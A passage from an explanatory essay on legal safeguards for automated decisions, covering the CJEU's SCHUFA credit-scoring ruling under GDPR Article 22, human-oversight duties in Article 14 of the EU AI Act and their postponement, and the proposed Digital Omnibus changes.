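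Counting scandals would not give a reliable failure rate either, because some failures never become scandals. Patients in the American health-cost programme could not have seen that equally sick patients were getting different scores; researchers discovered it through an audit. Hindsight can also make a false assumption look more obvious than it was. That excuse is weaker for Robodebt, because Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and tribunals rejected it while the scheme was running.

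Inquiries are better at testing claims about safeguards, such as the claim that false assumptions do little harm as long as people can complain and a court makes the final decision. Subpostmasters complained for years and appeared before judges and juries, who convicted many of them. In the Netherlands, the courts upheld the rule that ruined families. These cases show that having such safeguards is not enough, though they do not show that the safeguards usually fail.

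### When a score counts as the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, bases its scores on the assumption that a person will behave as people with similar characteristics have, for example by repaying a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have some allegedly incorrect entries erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

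Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the lender had been the only one to make a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it, because lenders generally don't have that information.

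In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low credit scores. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency may then calculate such scores only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.

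The ruling gives legal weight to what happens in practice, which helps when a bank's policy says that staff decide but they habitually follow a score. An applicant cannot see whether a loan officer thought about her case, but she has a better chance of showing that low scores nearly always lead to refusal. The test is imperfect, because staff who often agree with a score may still be considering each case.

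Whether a score counts as a decision also depends on how other companies behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about refusals. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60%, the same score might count as a decision at the first and as advice at the second. The court did not say how high the refusal rate must be for a score to count as a decision.

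The court said a national law authorising such scoring must require appropriate statistical methods and steps to correct inaccuracies, and must guard against discrimination. These requirements partly cover both the assumptions condition and the values condition, but they do not entitle anyone to a loan or guarantee that the score is right. In 2025 the same court ruled in a case about another agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's rights. Someone in OQ's position is therefore more likely to find out which entry in her file counted against her.

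### Human oversight in the AI Act

Data protection law gives rights to the person whom a decision affects. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is mainly concerned with the people who operate the system. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
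- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The high-risk category includes systems used to assess whether people qualify for public benefits or are creditworthy. The organisation that uses such a system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

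These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The ward's software would probably fall into the second group as a medical device.

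A private company has to make an existing system comply only if the system's design changes significantly after the starting date, while public authorities have until 2 August 2030. A welfare office could therefore run a model like the Dutch one for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied to it, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply in the meantime.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14, but they changed some related rules. The European Commission may now limit the oversight duty for certain products if another EU law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify them. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. This is in tension with requiring competent people to oversee AI, although the separate competence requirement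 for high-risk systems remains. Another change gives more organisations a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help a benefits office discover that its model treats one group unfairly.

Article 14 is a sensible minimum, but much depends on how organisations carry it out. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself, since the doctors who followed flawed advice from ChatGPT had learned to evaluate its answers critically. The power to override a model is not always much use either. A Dutch official who didn't know why the model had selected a family could override it, but had little basis for doing so.

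### Proposed changes to the rules on automated decisions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt even if the scheme had been European and the Act had been in force. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind, so it protects people from faulty formulas as well as faulty AI models.

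In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, raised the Dutch scandal in its campaign on the package.

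National governments seem to have resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, because it appeared to have dropped the new version of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Neither that law firm's summary nor Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists Article 22 among the changes. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament adopts its own position. Until the EU passes a new law, Article 22 applies as the court interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.
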